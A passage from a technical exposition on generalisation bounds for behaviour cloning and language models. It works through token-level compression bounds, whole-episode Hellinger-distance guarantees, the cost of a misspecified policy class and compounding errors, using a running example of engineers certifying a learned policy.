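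A comparison with Markov chains gives better evidence that the token-level bound is lower when a model finds patterns it can store compactly. A Markov chain predicts the next token from a table of how often each token followed the previous few. With one previous token, the chain's bound was 10.5 bits and that of a GPT-2 model restricted to the same context was 11.1. With four, the chain's bound was a vacuous 22.4 bits because its table had become so large, while GPT-2's fell to 7.9.

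In some applications, the training contexts are the ones that matter. Lotfi and colleagues cite antibody design, where biologists start from a known sequence and use a model to choose the amino acid at a given position. Their best antibody model had an error bound of 19.4%, compared with 96.6% for random guessing.

Counting steps in this way does not help the engineers. Their contexts are the recorded states, and a new token corresponds to asking the expert to act again in one of them. A deterministic expert would repeat its recorded action, so the left-hand side of the theorem would be exactly the training error. The engineers can compute that without the theorem, and it is zero for a network that has memorised all million steps. The theorem avoids the problem of dependent steps by leaving out new states, where the engineers need to know the network's error.

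### A bound that uses the variance

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by measuring how much the loss varies. Azuma's inequality, like Hoeffding's, allows for the largest possible variance. Freedman's inequality, an older result, is tighter when the variance is small, but it requires the true variance, which is unknown. Finzi and colleagues proved a version that needs only the training text. It replaces the unknown expected loss at each token with the average loss the model would have if the token were drawn from its own predicted distribution.

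Their theorem covers a model with N parameters and D training tokens, compressed to b bits per parameter. With the complexity

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2 + a negligible term,

the expected loss of some smoothed and compressed version is at most the original model's training loss plus four terms:

C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (compressed model's training loss − original model's training loss).

The largest term is usually the one containing ln V, which is the loss of random guessing. Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2C) is what smoothing adds to the bound, and the difference at the end is the increase in loss caused by compression. In the earlier theorem, the main term grew with √C instead of C, which gives a looser bound when C is below 1.

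Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case. A "compute-optimal" model, which gets the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, has about 20 training tokens per parameter. With b = 3 and V = 50,000, C is about 1/9 and ln V is about 11. They take Σ and the compression loss to be about 0.1 each. In nats per token, the four terms are

11/9 + 0.1/3 + 1.4/3 + 0.1 ≈ 1.22 + 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.10 ≈ 1.8.

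The training loss is about 2 nats, so the theorem caps the expected loss at about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to each token is therefore 13.5% on the training text and at least 2.2% on new tokens after the same contexts, while random guessing would give 0.002%. The bound is non-vacuous, but it allows a gap between training and expected loss that is nearly as large as the training loss.

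Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They used 4 bits per parameter and dropped the largest model because it did not compress properly. As the models grew, the bound and the training loss improved, and both the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from compression fell. The bound's two largest terms stayed about the same because they depend on the ratio of parameters to tokens, which they held fixed.

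Many developers train models on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which tightens the bound. With 200 tokens per parameter and the other values unchanged, the gap in the typical case falls from about 1.8 nats to about 0.4. The second figure may be too low, because a model trained on more data per parameter could be harder to compress.

Finzi and colleagues also tried to measure a model's complexity without counting parameters. They estimated how much information the model had taken from its data by adding up, over the course of training, how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final model's loss. This quantity grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, and they project that it will fall below the compressed file size somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. The result is evidence about how bounds will change with scale, but it is not a certificate, because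 the calculation subtracts the length of one particular encoding of the data. A strict upper limit on the model's information would require the length of the shortest possible encoding.

### Log loss and the unknown entropy of text

Even a tight bound on the log loss, covering new contexts as well as new tokens, would not show how closely a model matches its source. Write p for the source's probabilities for the next token in some context and q for the model's. The expected log loss is

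Σ p·ln(1/q) = Σ p·ln(1/p) + Σ p·ln(p/q).

The first sum on the right is the source's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the source is even to someone who knows p. The second is KL(p‖q), the divergence of the model from the source, which is the part that matters for imitation.

A learner that always gives two actions a probability of one half each has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whichever action the expert takes. If the expert chooses by flipping a fair coin, the entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is zero, so the learner is a perfect copy. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 0.69, and the learner has learned nothing about the choice.

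Turning a bound on the log loss into a useful bound on the divergence requires a lower limit on the entropy. Any language model's loss gives an upper limit, since the divergence can't be negative, but it gives no lower limit. Researchers could return a restartable expert to the same state many times and count its choices, but they can't do this with the people who wrote existing text. Finzi and colleagues describe the entropy of text as the irreducible part of the loss, and scaling laws include a constant for it. Researchers estimate that constant by fitting a curve to the losses of existing models, so it is an extrapolation and not a proven limit.

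In the typical case, the cap on the loss is 3.8 nats. The divergence is then at most 1.8 nats if the entropy is 2 nats, but could be as much as 2.8 if the entropy is 1 nat. Even 1.8 nats is far too large for a sequential analysis. For an expert that randomises, the relevant distance is the total variation between p and q, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. This equals the chance that the two policies disagree when they share their random draws as far as possible, so it can replace ε in the quadratic bound. A divergence of 1.8 nats guarantees only that this distance is below about 0.91. The standard inequality guarantees a distance of at most 0.0001 only if the divergence is at most 0.00000002 nats per token.

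A deterministic expert has no entropy, so for the engineers a bound on the log loss is also a bound on the divergence. It also limits the per-step error, because whenever the learner's most probable action differs from the expert's, the learner has given the expert's action a probability of at most one half, and its loss is at least 0.69 nats. The error rate is therefore at most the expected log loss divided by 0.69, and an expected loss of 0.00007 nats would guarantee that the learner meets the engineers' target. For text with a loss of 2 nats, the same inequality limits the error rate to 2.9, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

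### Bounds for networks as trained

Most of the bounds above apply to altered networks, but several recent papers propose bounds for the original networks. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, report bounds for 30 unmodified image classifiers, the largest with about 645 million parameters. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and compute the bound from the training error and the number of training images in each region. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, the bounds range from about 30% to 56%. One network has a test error of 20.3% and a bound of 30.0%.

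The theorem behind these bounds has a counterexample. For a given set of regions, the bound adds the same amount to every network's training error, and in the results with the simplest regions that amount is 36.65 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues fitted a network to 95% of a million random labels, and the formula would put that network's true error at no more than about 42%. Random labels can't be predicted, so with 1,000 categories the true error is 99.9%. Than and Phan state the theorem for networks that depend on the training data, so it should cover this one. Their proof appears to go wrong where it treats the training images as fresh draws even after conditioning on the trained network.

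Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound of this type on held-out images, for which that objection doesn't arise. The upper bounds on error were 86.6% for handwritten digits and 90.6% for CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error of random guessing. A bound based on the size of the weights was vacuous, exceeding 100% error by many orders of magnitude.

Their own method, which goes through a simpler substitute, applies to the unmodified network. Its best error bound for handwritten digits was 1.79%, for a network with a test error of 0.50%. That bound is 179 times the engineers' target. Estimating how often the two networks disagree requires only unlabelled inputs, which helps when expert labels are expensive. But the engineers would need both the disagreement rate and the substitute's error to be tiny. If each took half the permitted error and half the failure probability, they would need about 74,000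 labelled states on which the substitute made no errors, and another 74,000 unlabelled states on which the two networks never disagreed. Testing the original network directly takes 30,000 labelled states.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, bound the log loss of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, which are unmodified apart from the usual smoothing. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the evaluation data activate P of the dictionary's m features, the complexity term in the bound is P·ln(em/P), an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features. The bound also includes the difference in loss between the original model and a version that uses only the reconstructed activity.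 They report non-vacuous bounds from about 50,000 evaluation samples.

Because both networks are fixed before the evaluation, an ordinary test bound applies without counting features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a Hoeffding bound on the frozen model "would be numerically tighter" but argue that their version gives more insight into the model's structure. If 10,000 of 25,000 features are active, their bound's complexity penalty is about 19,000 nats, which makes the square-root term in Hoeffding's formula about 80 times as large as it would be without the penalty.

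### Prompts and rewards that a program can check

Compression bounds are much tighter when the data influence only a small part of the system. Suppose the engineers use their recordings only to choose a 20-token prompt for a language model that existed before the recordings were made. With 50,000 possible tokens, describing the prompt takes at most 20·ln 50,000, or 216 nats. If the prompted model agrees with the expert on each of 10,000 independent examples, its error is at most 2.2%. If a second language model supplies the prior, natural phrasing takes fewer nats to describe than gibberish. At 3 nats per token, the prompt takes 60 nats and the bound falls to 0.63%. Lotfi and colleagues count a 2023 paper by Akinwande and colleagues, on prompts for models that combine images and text, among the successes of this kind of theory.

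The bound applies to the frozen model with the chosen prompt, and the model does not need to be compressed or randomised. Even with the better prior, certifying an error of 0.0001 would still take about 630,000 examples. Like a held-out test, the bound fails if the model's original training data included the recordings.

The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on code, and training makes successful answers more likely. Each problem is one independently drawn example, and the error is the probability that the final model's answer fails the check. The bound's complexity term depends on the size of the file that describes how training changed the starting model. Successes recorded during training came from earlier versions of the model, so the engineers would have to run the final model on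 the training problems again to measure its training error.

Unlike the others, this kind of bound applies to a failure rate that already includes the effects of the model's own earlier mistakes, because the model produces the whole answer itself. If a failed answer loses at most 100 points and a successful one loses nothing, a failure rate of 1% meets the engineers' tolerance, without requiring an error of 0.0001 at each step. With 10,000 training problems and no failures, the bound certifies this rate only if the change to the model fits in about 140 bits, whereas a test on 300 new problems with no failures certifies it for a change of any size.

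## Bounding the error of whole episodes

A test on 300 new problems was enough to certify a 1% failure rate because each complete answer either passed or failed. The engineers in the worked example can likewise score their learner by episode instead of by step. They would then need to bound the whole-episode disagreement ρ, the probability that the learner would choose differently from the expert at least once in an episode that the expert runs.

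### From disagreement to lost reward

Imagine again that the expert and the learner run side by side with the same luck. In an episode where they never disagree, they earn the same reward. In any other episode the learner loses at most R, the largest total reward that an episode can give. Therefore

expected loss ≤ R·ρ.

In the worked example, R is 100 points, so a tolerance of 1 point requires ρ ≤ 0.01. The only factor of T is the one in R.

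Foster and colleagues prove this inequality for policies that randomise as well. Their proof depends on a property of ρ that the per-step error lacks: it has the same value whether the expert or the learner runs the episode. To see why, write out the probability that the two policies agree at every step when the expert is in charge:

1 − ρ = Σ P(s₁) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · πᴱ(aₜ | sₜ) · πᴸ(aₜ | sₜ).

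The sum runs over all possible sequences of states and actions, and P stands for the environment's probabilities. If the learner acts instead of the expert, the environment responds to the learner's actions, but in these episodes they are the same as the expert's. Exchanging πᴱ and πᴸ therefore leaves the formula unchanged. The two policies can visit very different states after they first choose different actions, but by then the episode already counts as a disagreement.

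In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, the learner's per-step error is 0.0001 on the expert's states and 0.01 on its own. Its ρ is 0.01 on both sets of states, and R·ρ gives the true loss of 1 point.

The engineers still need an equally good learner with this approach. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, ρ ≤ 0.01 requires a per-step error of about 0.0001. But it is much easier to gather evidence about ρ than about the per-step error.

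### Testing 300 episodes

Each held-out episode is an independent draw, so Langford's binomial calculation applies with ρ in place of ε. If the learner agrees with the expert at every step of 300 held-out episodes, then at 95% confidence

ρ ≤ ln 20 / 300 ≈ 0.01,

and the expected loss is at most 1 point. The per-step route needed 30,000 independent states, each from a different episode, which is three times as many episodes as the engineers recorded.

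The earlier learner, which gets every step wrong in one episode out of a thousand, has a ρ of only 0.001. It therefore loses at most 0.1 points per episode, though the T²ε bound would allow it to lose 10. Engineers who treated the steps of this test as independent would probably certify too low an ε for it, but their conclusion about reward would still be right because the loss is so small.

A policy with ρ = 0.005, half the permitted value, still passes only 22% of the time, as in the per-step test. But the engineers now have enough episodes for a larger test. If they hold out 2,550 episodes, they can allow disagreements in up to 17 of them and still certify ρ ≤ 0.01. A policy with ρ = 0.005 then passes 90% of the time, and 7,450 episodes remain for training.

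Recording faults matter as much as before, since a fault in 1 step out of 1,000 would spoil nearly 10% of episodes. The way the deployed policy picks its actions also matters. A network that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at every step will disagree with the expert in nearly 10% of episodes if it samples from its probabilities, but never if it always takes the most probable action.

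### What the training episodes can support

The union bound also works with whole episodes. Count a policy as fitting an episode only if it agrees with the expert at all 100 steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all n training episodes then satisfies

ρ ≤ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This is the simple realisable bound with ρ in place of ε. As with answers that a program can check, 10,000 episodes certify ρ ≤ 0.01 only for a class of at most about 140 bits, or 17 parameters of 8 bits each. The engineers' network has 8 million bits and would need about 555 million episodes. That is a hundredth of what the per-step route required, but at a minute each, the episodes would still take over 1,000 years.

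Foster and colleagues believe that they were the first to state this result for behaviour cloning, but they warn that it is fragile because it requires a perfect fit. If the trained policy still disagrees with the data at 1 recorded step in 10,000, 1% of the training episodes could contain an error, and in the worst case the extra factor of T returns. Their main theorem, which uses the log loss, is less sensitive to imperfect training.

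### Why log loss fits whole episodes

A policy π produces the episode o = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) with probability

P^π(o) = P(s₁) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ).

The logarithm of this product is a sum, and the environment's terms in it are the same for every policy. Minimising total log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Training fits the distribution of whole episodes even though it compares only single actions, and the engineers don't need to know how the environment works.

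Foster and colleagues measure the quality of the fit by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's episodes and the expert's:

D² = Σₒ ( √Pᴸ(o) − √Pᴱ(o) )² = 2 − 2·Σₒ √( Pᴸ(o)·Pᴱ(o) ).

D² is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if no episode is possible under both. For two deterministic policies it is exactly 2ρ. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in front, which halves all these values.)

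If the policy class contains the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

D² ≤ 2·ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

For a fixed policy π and an episode o drawn from the expert, the ratio P^π(o)/Pᴱ(o) compares how probable the episode is under the two policies. The square root of this ratio has an average of 1 − D²/2, so the product of the square roots over n independent episodes has an average of (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds (|Π|/δ)·e^(−nD²/2) with probability at most δ/|Π|. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, this happens for no policy in the class. But for the policy that training returns, the product is at least 1, because the expert is in the class and training picks the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable. So 1 ≤ (|Π|/δ)·e^(−nD²/2), which rearranges to the bound.

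The square root also removes the need for the smoothing that Lotfi and colleagues used, because a policy that gives a recorded action a near-zero probability only makes the product smaller.

### From Hellinger distance to lost reward

For a deterministic expert, the rest of the argument compares D² with ρ. The possible episodes are of two kinds: those where every action is the one the expert would take, and those where at least one action differs. The expert never produces an episode of the second kind, so Pᴱ(o) is zero and the episode adds exactly Pᴸ(o) to the sum that defines D². Together, these episodes add the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once when the learner chooses the actions.

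This probability is ρ on the learner's episodes, which is the same as ρ on the expert's. The change of state distribution, which costs a factor of T in the per-step analysis, costs nothing here. Hence ρ ≤ D², and the expected loss is at most R·D². Foster and colleagues compare the two quantities through a third measure of distance, which loses a constant factor, so their theorem is

expected loss ≤ 4R·D².

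Together with the bound on D², this gives their main result for deterministic experts:

expected loss ≤ 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

In the worked example, a loss of at most 1 point requires ln(2|Π|/δ) to be no more than 12.5, so the policy class can have at most about 6,700 members, or 13 bits. Without the lost constants, the limit would be about 68 bits, still less than the 140 bits that the simple bound allows.

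The log-loss theorem has the advantage of not needing a perfect fit. If the learner's total log loss per episode is slightly above the lowest in the class, the guarantee worsens in proportion to R times the excess, instead of RT times the error. The theorem also allows policies that randomise, as nearly all neural networks trained on log loss do.

### Why the sample size is the number of episodes

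A longer episode contains more recorded actions but may not supply more evidence. Foster and colleagues show this with an example that has two states and two candidate experts. Every episode stays in the state where it starts, and the experts act differently only in the rare state, so recording more actions in the common state doesn't help tell them apart.

Suppose that 1 episode in 10,000 starts in the rare state. There is then a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded episodes include none that start there. In that case, the learner could only guess which expert produced the episodes, even if they contained a million steps in total. Doubling the length of each episode would double the number of steps but leave the 37% chance unchanged.

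A wrong guess loses all T points in each rare episode. Foster and colleagues set the frequency of the rare state to suit n and prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below c·T/n on all such problems, where c is a constant. This holds even if the algorithm can question the expert during training and a single mistake loses only 1 point. Linear growth in T is therefore unavoidable in general when rewards come at every step.

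Longer episodes do help in some environments. If each step presents a new, independent situation and one rule covers all of them, an episode of T steps counts as T examples. The engineers would have to show that their environment meets both conditions before counting each step as an example.

### When the horizon comes back

The bound R·ln|Π|/n can grow with T in two places. R grows if reward comes at every step, and ln|Π| grows if the policy has separate parameters for each time step. Write Π₁ for the set of rules available at a single step. Ignoring constants and δ, the bounds for a deterministic expert are:

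| Reward | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point per episode | ln\|Π₁\|/n | T·ln\|Π₁\|/n |
| Up to 1 point per step | T·ln\|Π₁\|/n | T²·ln\|Π₁\|/n |

Suppose the environment has 1,000 states with 4 actions in each, and the learner memorises one action per state. Then ln|Π| is about 1,386, and with 10,000 episodes the simple bound on ρ limits the loss to about 14 points. If the learner needs a separate list of actions for each of the 100 time steps, ln|Π| is 100 times as large and the bound is vacuous. Most networks, including the transformers behind language models, use the same parameters at every step.

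The bottom right corner of the table explains an apparent conflict with earlier work. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that every algorithm has an expected loss of at least the order of |S|T²/n on some problem with |S| states, even if the expert is deterministic and answers questions during training. In a state that never came up, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads. This result allows the expert to follow a different rule at each time step, so one factor of T comes from the reward and the other from the size of the class.

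Ross and Bagnell's example, in contrast, shows how much a learner with a given ε can lose, but not that behaviour cloning would produce such a learner. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that cloning loses nothing on that example after one recorded episode, because the episode shows the right action in state 0 and the learner never reaches state 2.

The older argument bounded ε by ln|Π|/n and multiplied that bound by T². The bound on ε is nearly exact when the learner errs at every step of a few rare episodes, so that ε = ρ. The factor T² is exact when each bad episode contains a single early mistake, so that ε = ρ/T. Bounding ρ directly avoids combining these two worst cases, which cannot both hold for the same learner.

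### Experts that randomise

Suppose the expert takes its usual action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. A perfect copy draws its own actions with the same probabilities, so the two agree at a given step about 98% of the time, and at all 100 steps only 14% of the time. The copy loses no reward, but its ρ is 0.86, so we could not use any limit on ρ to distinguish it from a bad learner.

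A perfect copy of the expert has a Hellinger distance of zero, and the bound of 2·ln(|Π|/δ)/n on D² still holds. But engineers who see only the expert's actions can't compute D² on held-out episodes, because the formula contains the expert's probabilities. Without that easy test, they have only the bound from the training data.

The conversion to reward is also worse. In general the loss is at most R·D, rather than a multiple of R·D², so this bound shrinks like 1/√n. For a class of 140 bits, the engineers would need about 2 million episodes instead of 10,000. The difficulty is the same as in estimating a coin's bias. Suppose a single random choice decides whether the expert earns 100 points or none, and the expert makes the good choice 51% of the time. A learner that makes it 50% of the time loses 1 point on average, and telling the two apart takes tens of thousands of episodes.

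Not every random choice matters so much, and Foster and colleagues refine the bound to take account of this. Write Vₜ(s) for the reward that the expert can expect from state s onwards, and Qₜ(s, a) for what it can expect after taking action a there. The variance

σ² = Σₜ E[ ( Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) )² ]

measures how much the expert's own random choices change its prospects. Apart from constants and logarithms, the loss is at most σ·D + R·D². If the expert only flips coins between equally good actions, σ is zero and the faster 1/n rate returns. This covers the coin-flipping expert for whom Syed and Schapire's theorems were useless. If no single choice changes the expected reward by more than 1 point, σ² is at most T, so in the worked example σ is at most 10 instead of 100. They also prove that the term with σ is unavoidable, even for algorithms that can question the expert.

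*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* obtains a faster rate, about 1/n, for randomising experts in environments with few states, but it bounds the loss averaged over all possible data sets. A learner that copies the observed frequencies takes the better action slightly too often with some data sets and slightly too rarely with others, and these errors cancel in the average. The engineers have one data set and want 95% confidence about it, so the slower rate applies to them.

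### Long texts as episodes

A language model fits this framework if the prompt is the first state, each token is an action and the whole text is the episode. If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and none otherwise, R is 1 for a text of any length. Foster and colleagues infer that the errors that build up in long texts may come from failing to learn the distribution of texts well, rather than from the fundamental limit of next-token prediction that LeCun and others had suggested.

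Length can still matter through D². If the squared Hellinger distance at each token is d whatever came before, then for the whole text

D² = 2 − 2·(1 − d/2)ᵀ,

which approaches its maximum of 2 exponentially, much as in LeCun's formula. The theorem escapes this because its limit on D² does not depend on T. With a fixed number of training texts and a fixed class, longer texts must bring a smaller d, whereas LeCun holds the error rate constant. For real language models, however, the limit on D² is below 2 only if the model's description takes less than about 1.44 bits per training text. The theorem therefore shows that errors need not compound, without showing that they don't in any particular model.

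### Experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training learners on episodes of different lengths. In each experiment the expert was a neural network, and the learner had the same architecture but started from new random parameters, so the policy class contained the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 point per episode on average, whatever the episode length.

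In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the learner sees the screen and picks one of nine actions. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the scaled loss stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer episodes helped in BeamRider because they contained more state-action pairs.

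For text generation, a small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, earning 1 point for a valid string and nothing otherwise. The loss rose with the horizon, although Foster and colleagues describe performance in their introduction as largely independent of it. They attribute the rise to the task itself, since longer strings take a more complex policy. Their evidence is that the size of the expert's weights also grew with the horizon, but this is weak support because measures based on weight size have predicted generalisation poorly. The pattern was similar but milder in a simple driving game.

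The flat results agree with the theorem but do not confirm it, because they are also consistent with the quadratic bound, which is only an upper limit. Mistakes may simply do little harm in Walker2d and BeamRider. The experiments also do not show that log loss was responsible, because training on squared error gave similar results in Walker2d and the driving game, the two environments where the comparison worked.

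The most useful finding for someone monitoring training comes from a single run in Walker2d with 500 episodes of 500 steps. With log loss, the loss on held-out recordings tracked the reward the learner earned when it acted by itself. With squared error the connection was weaker, and some policies with similar held-out error earned very different rewards. The Hellinger distance predicted reward well in both cases.

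### Continuous actions and noisy experts

The theorem is also uninformative for Walker2d. Each action consists of six real numbers and the expert is deterministic, so exact agreement is as unlikely as it is with a steering angle. Without exact agreement, ρ and the Hellinger distance are both at their maximum, however close the learner's actions are to the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in such settings errors can compound exponentially with the horizon, and that even infinitely long demonstrations do not prevent this. One response is to round the actions to a finite set, which *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses. The engineers could then count disagreements again, but they would also have to account for the reward lost through rounding.

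The expert may also make slips that the learner should not copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that at each step the recorded expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The 2024 theorem still covers imitation of the noisy expert. But matching the clean policy from recordings alone requires, in the worst case, a number of episodes that grows like (1 − η)^(−T), even if the engineers know the noise distribution exactly and the clean policy is deterministic.

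With T = 100 and η = 0.01, 37% of the recorded episodes contain no slip, and the extra factor is about 3. With η = 0.1, only about 1 episode in 38,000 has no slip. At that rate, if a crucial state comes at the end and one slip is enough to miss it, 10,000 recordings will probably not include it, although the clean policy would reach it every time.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that asking the noisy expert for actions in the learner's own states removes the exponential growth. They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a model that writes out its intermediate results. Behaviour cloning learned fastest when the expert made no errors. But when each of the expert's tokens had a 20% chance of starting an error that ruined the rest of the working, cloning learned nothing after more than a million expert interactions, while their method reached perfect accuracy. A standard method that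 also queries the expert on the learner's outputs failed too, so querying alone was not enough.

Foster and colleagues' claim that such queries cannot improve on cloning in general also depends on measuring the expert's labelling by the episode. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each labelled state instead and prove that queries can then require less labelling than cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from.

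On school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues found that every method with queries beat cloning by a wide margin, even with the cleaner of their two experts. The learner had 270 million parameters and the expert had a billion, so the policy class may not have contained the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that when the class does not contain the expert, the guarantee for log loss can worsen in proportion to T, however much data there is.

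## Checking whether the learner can match the expert

Suppose the engineers' expert can see a warning light that the network does not receive as input. At each step the light comes on with probability 1 in 1,000, whatever has happened before, and when it does, the expert departs from its usual action. The network's best option is to take the usual action every time. It is then wrong at 0.1% of steps, but its whole-episode disagreement ρ is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, so it could lose up to 9.5 points per episode. More recordings would not help, because the class is misspecified.

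The log-loss theorem for whole episodes assumes that the class does contain the expert. Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what can replace it when the class does not. They look for guarantees of the form

D² ≤ C·D²_best + (a term that shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows).

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's episodes and the expert's, and D²_best is the smallest value that any policy in the class achieves. The approximation factor C is at least 1. With a deterministic expert, the engineers need D² to be at most 0.01. Given sufficient data, D²_best can be as high as 0.01 if C is 1, but it has to be at most 0.0001 if C is 100.

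### How log loss can choose the worse model

For training on log loss, which includes next-token prediction, C grows with the length of the episode. An example adapted from one of Rohatgi and colleagues' proofs shows why. Of the 10,000 recorded episodes, about 1,000 start in an occasional situation, 10 start in a rare one and the rest are ordinary. The class contains only two models:

- Model A copies the expert perfectly except in rare episodes, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1 at each of the 100 steps.
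- Model B copies the expert perfectly except at the first step of occasional episodes, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.4.

Model A departs from the expert in 0.1% of episodes. Model B, which samples its actions from its predicted probabilities, departs in 6%. If each episode with a departure loses 100 points, A loses an average of 0.1 points per episode and B loses 6.

B nevertheless has the lower log loss. Each step of a rare episode adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to A's total, so the 10 rare episodes add about 2,300. B's total is about 916, because each of the 1,000 episodes adds ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, once. A loss summed over steps can count the same bad episode 100 times, even though that episode can lose its 100 points only once. More data would make the choice of B more certain.

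This cannot happen if the class contains the expert, because no other policy can have a lower expected log loss. A real network could also probably find a compromise between A and B. If the engineers had to choose between them, they should count the held-out episodes that contain a disagreement. In 1,000 held-out episodes, they would expect about 1 for A and 60 for B.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, C is at most of the order of T·ln W/δ, where W is the largest ratio of the expert's probability for an action to a model's. If the engineers' network never gives the expert's action a probability below 0.001, W is 1,000 and T·ln W is about 690. Ignoring constants and the factor 1/δ, the class would then need to contain a policy with a D² of about 0.000014. If a model can give a recorded action a probability of zero, W is infinite, C has no upper limit, and one such action in one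 episode is enough to rule out a model that is otherwise the best.

Two changes to training reduce C, though neither removes the factor of T. Cross-validation removes 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence. The engineers would divide their episodes into eight groups, train a separate policy on each of four groups, and use the other four to choose among the policies. But each policy would learn from only an eighth of the data.

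Smoothing removes the dependence on W, but it requires the expert's probabilities. These are available when a large language model is the expert and a smaller one is the learner. Training then computes the loss on a mixture of the two models' probabilities, with a tiny weight on the expert's, so the loss on any recorded action cannot exceed a fixed amount.

### What a better objective could achieve

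The factor of T is not a limit on what the data can reveal. Rohatgi and colleagues apply a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator of Baraud and Birgé (its ρ has nothing to do with whole-episode disagreement), and prove that its C is a constant. The method compares policies in pairs. For each recorded episode, let x be the episode's probability under a candidate divided by its probability under a rival, and score the candidate by

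τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x).

Lower scores are better. Each score lies between −1 and 1, so a single episode adds at most 1 to a model's total, however improbable the episode is under that model. The method returns the policy whose highest total against any rival is lowest.

In the example, the 10 rare episodes add almost 10 to A's score against B. In each of the 1,000 occasional episodes, x is 1/0.4, or 2.5, which gives a score of −0.225, so together they add −225. A therefore beats B by about 215.

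The constant in the proof is 68, not much below the engineers' T of 100, so the improvement matters mainly for much longer episodes. Comparing four trained policies is easy, but the full method is impractical for a network because it has to search the whole policy class for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method whose loss adds up over steps has a C of at least the order of T. This holds even if the method is given the expert's exact probabilities and can take account of the rules it has already chosen for earlier steps. But the proof uses a class with a separate rule for each step, which most networks don't have. D²_best in that class is 2^(−T), or about 10⁻³⁰ for T = 100, and a hundred times as much is still negligible. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee for these methods, but it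 doesn't show that a class with a D²_best of 0.0001 must produce a learner with a D² of 0.01.

Rohatgi and colleagues study whether another kind of efficient method could avoid the factor, using a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. They assume, as some cryptographers do, that no efficient algorithm can learn a parity function when some of the labels are wrong. It follows that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant C, or roughly any C that grows more slowly than every power of T, though a factor of √T remains possible.

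If the vocabulary has only two tokens, an algorithm can also use more computation to reduce the factor C to the order of T/K, by learning the text in blocks of K tokens. The data and time it needs then include a factor of the order of 2 to the power K², even with the other constants set to 1. With T = 100, blocks of 10 tokens would make T/K equal to 10, but the factor in the data and time would be about 2¹⁰⁰.

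Changing the objective is therefore unlikely to help much when the class is badly misspecified. Giving the network the missing input or more capacity reduces D²_best, which helps for any value of C. For language models trained on general text, D²_best may be too large for any such guarantee to be useful. If the best model's squared Hellinger distance is only 0.001 at each token, it is 1.99 over a text of 10,000 tokens, out of a maximum of 2. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that D²_best is the right measure for these models.

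### When actions are continuous

With continuous actions such as steering angles, the learner's error is the distance between its action and the expert's, rather than a count of disagreements. How much a small error matters depends on whether the environment shrinks or enlarges it.

Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Take two runs with states xₜ and x′ₜ and actions uₜ and u′ₜ. The system is exponentially stable if, for some constants K ≥ 1 and r < 1,

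distance between xₜ₊₁ and x′ₜ₊₁ ≤ K·rᵗ·|x₁ − x′₁| + Σₖ K·rᵗ⁻ᵏ·|uₖ − u′ₖ|, with the sum running from k = 1 to t.

The effect of an old error therefore shrinks over time. A system can be stable in open loop, when someone fixes the actions in advance, and in closed loop, when a policy chooses each action after seeing the state.

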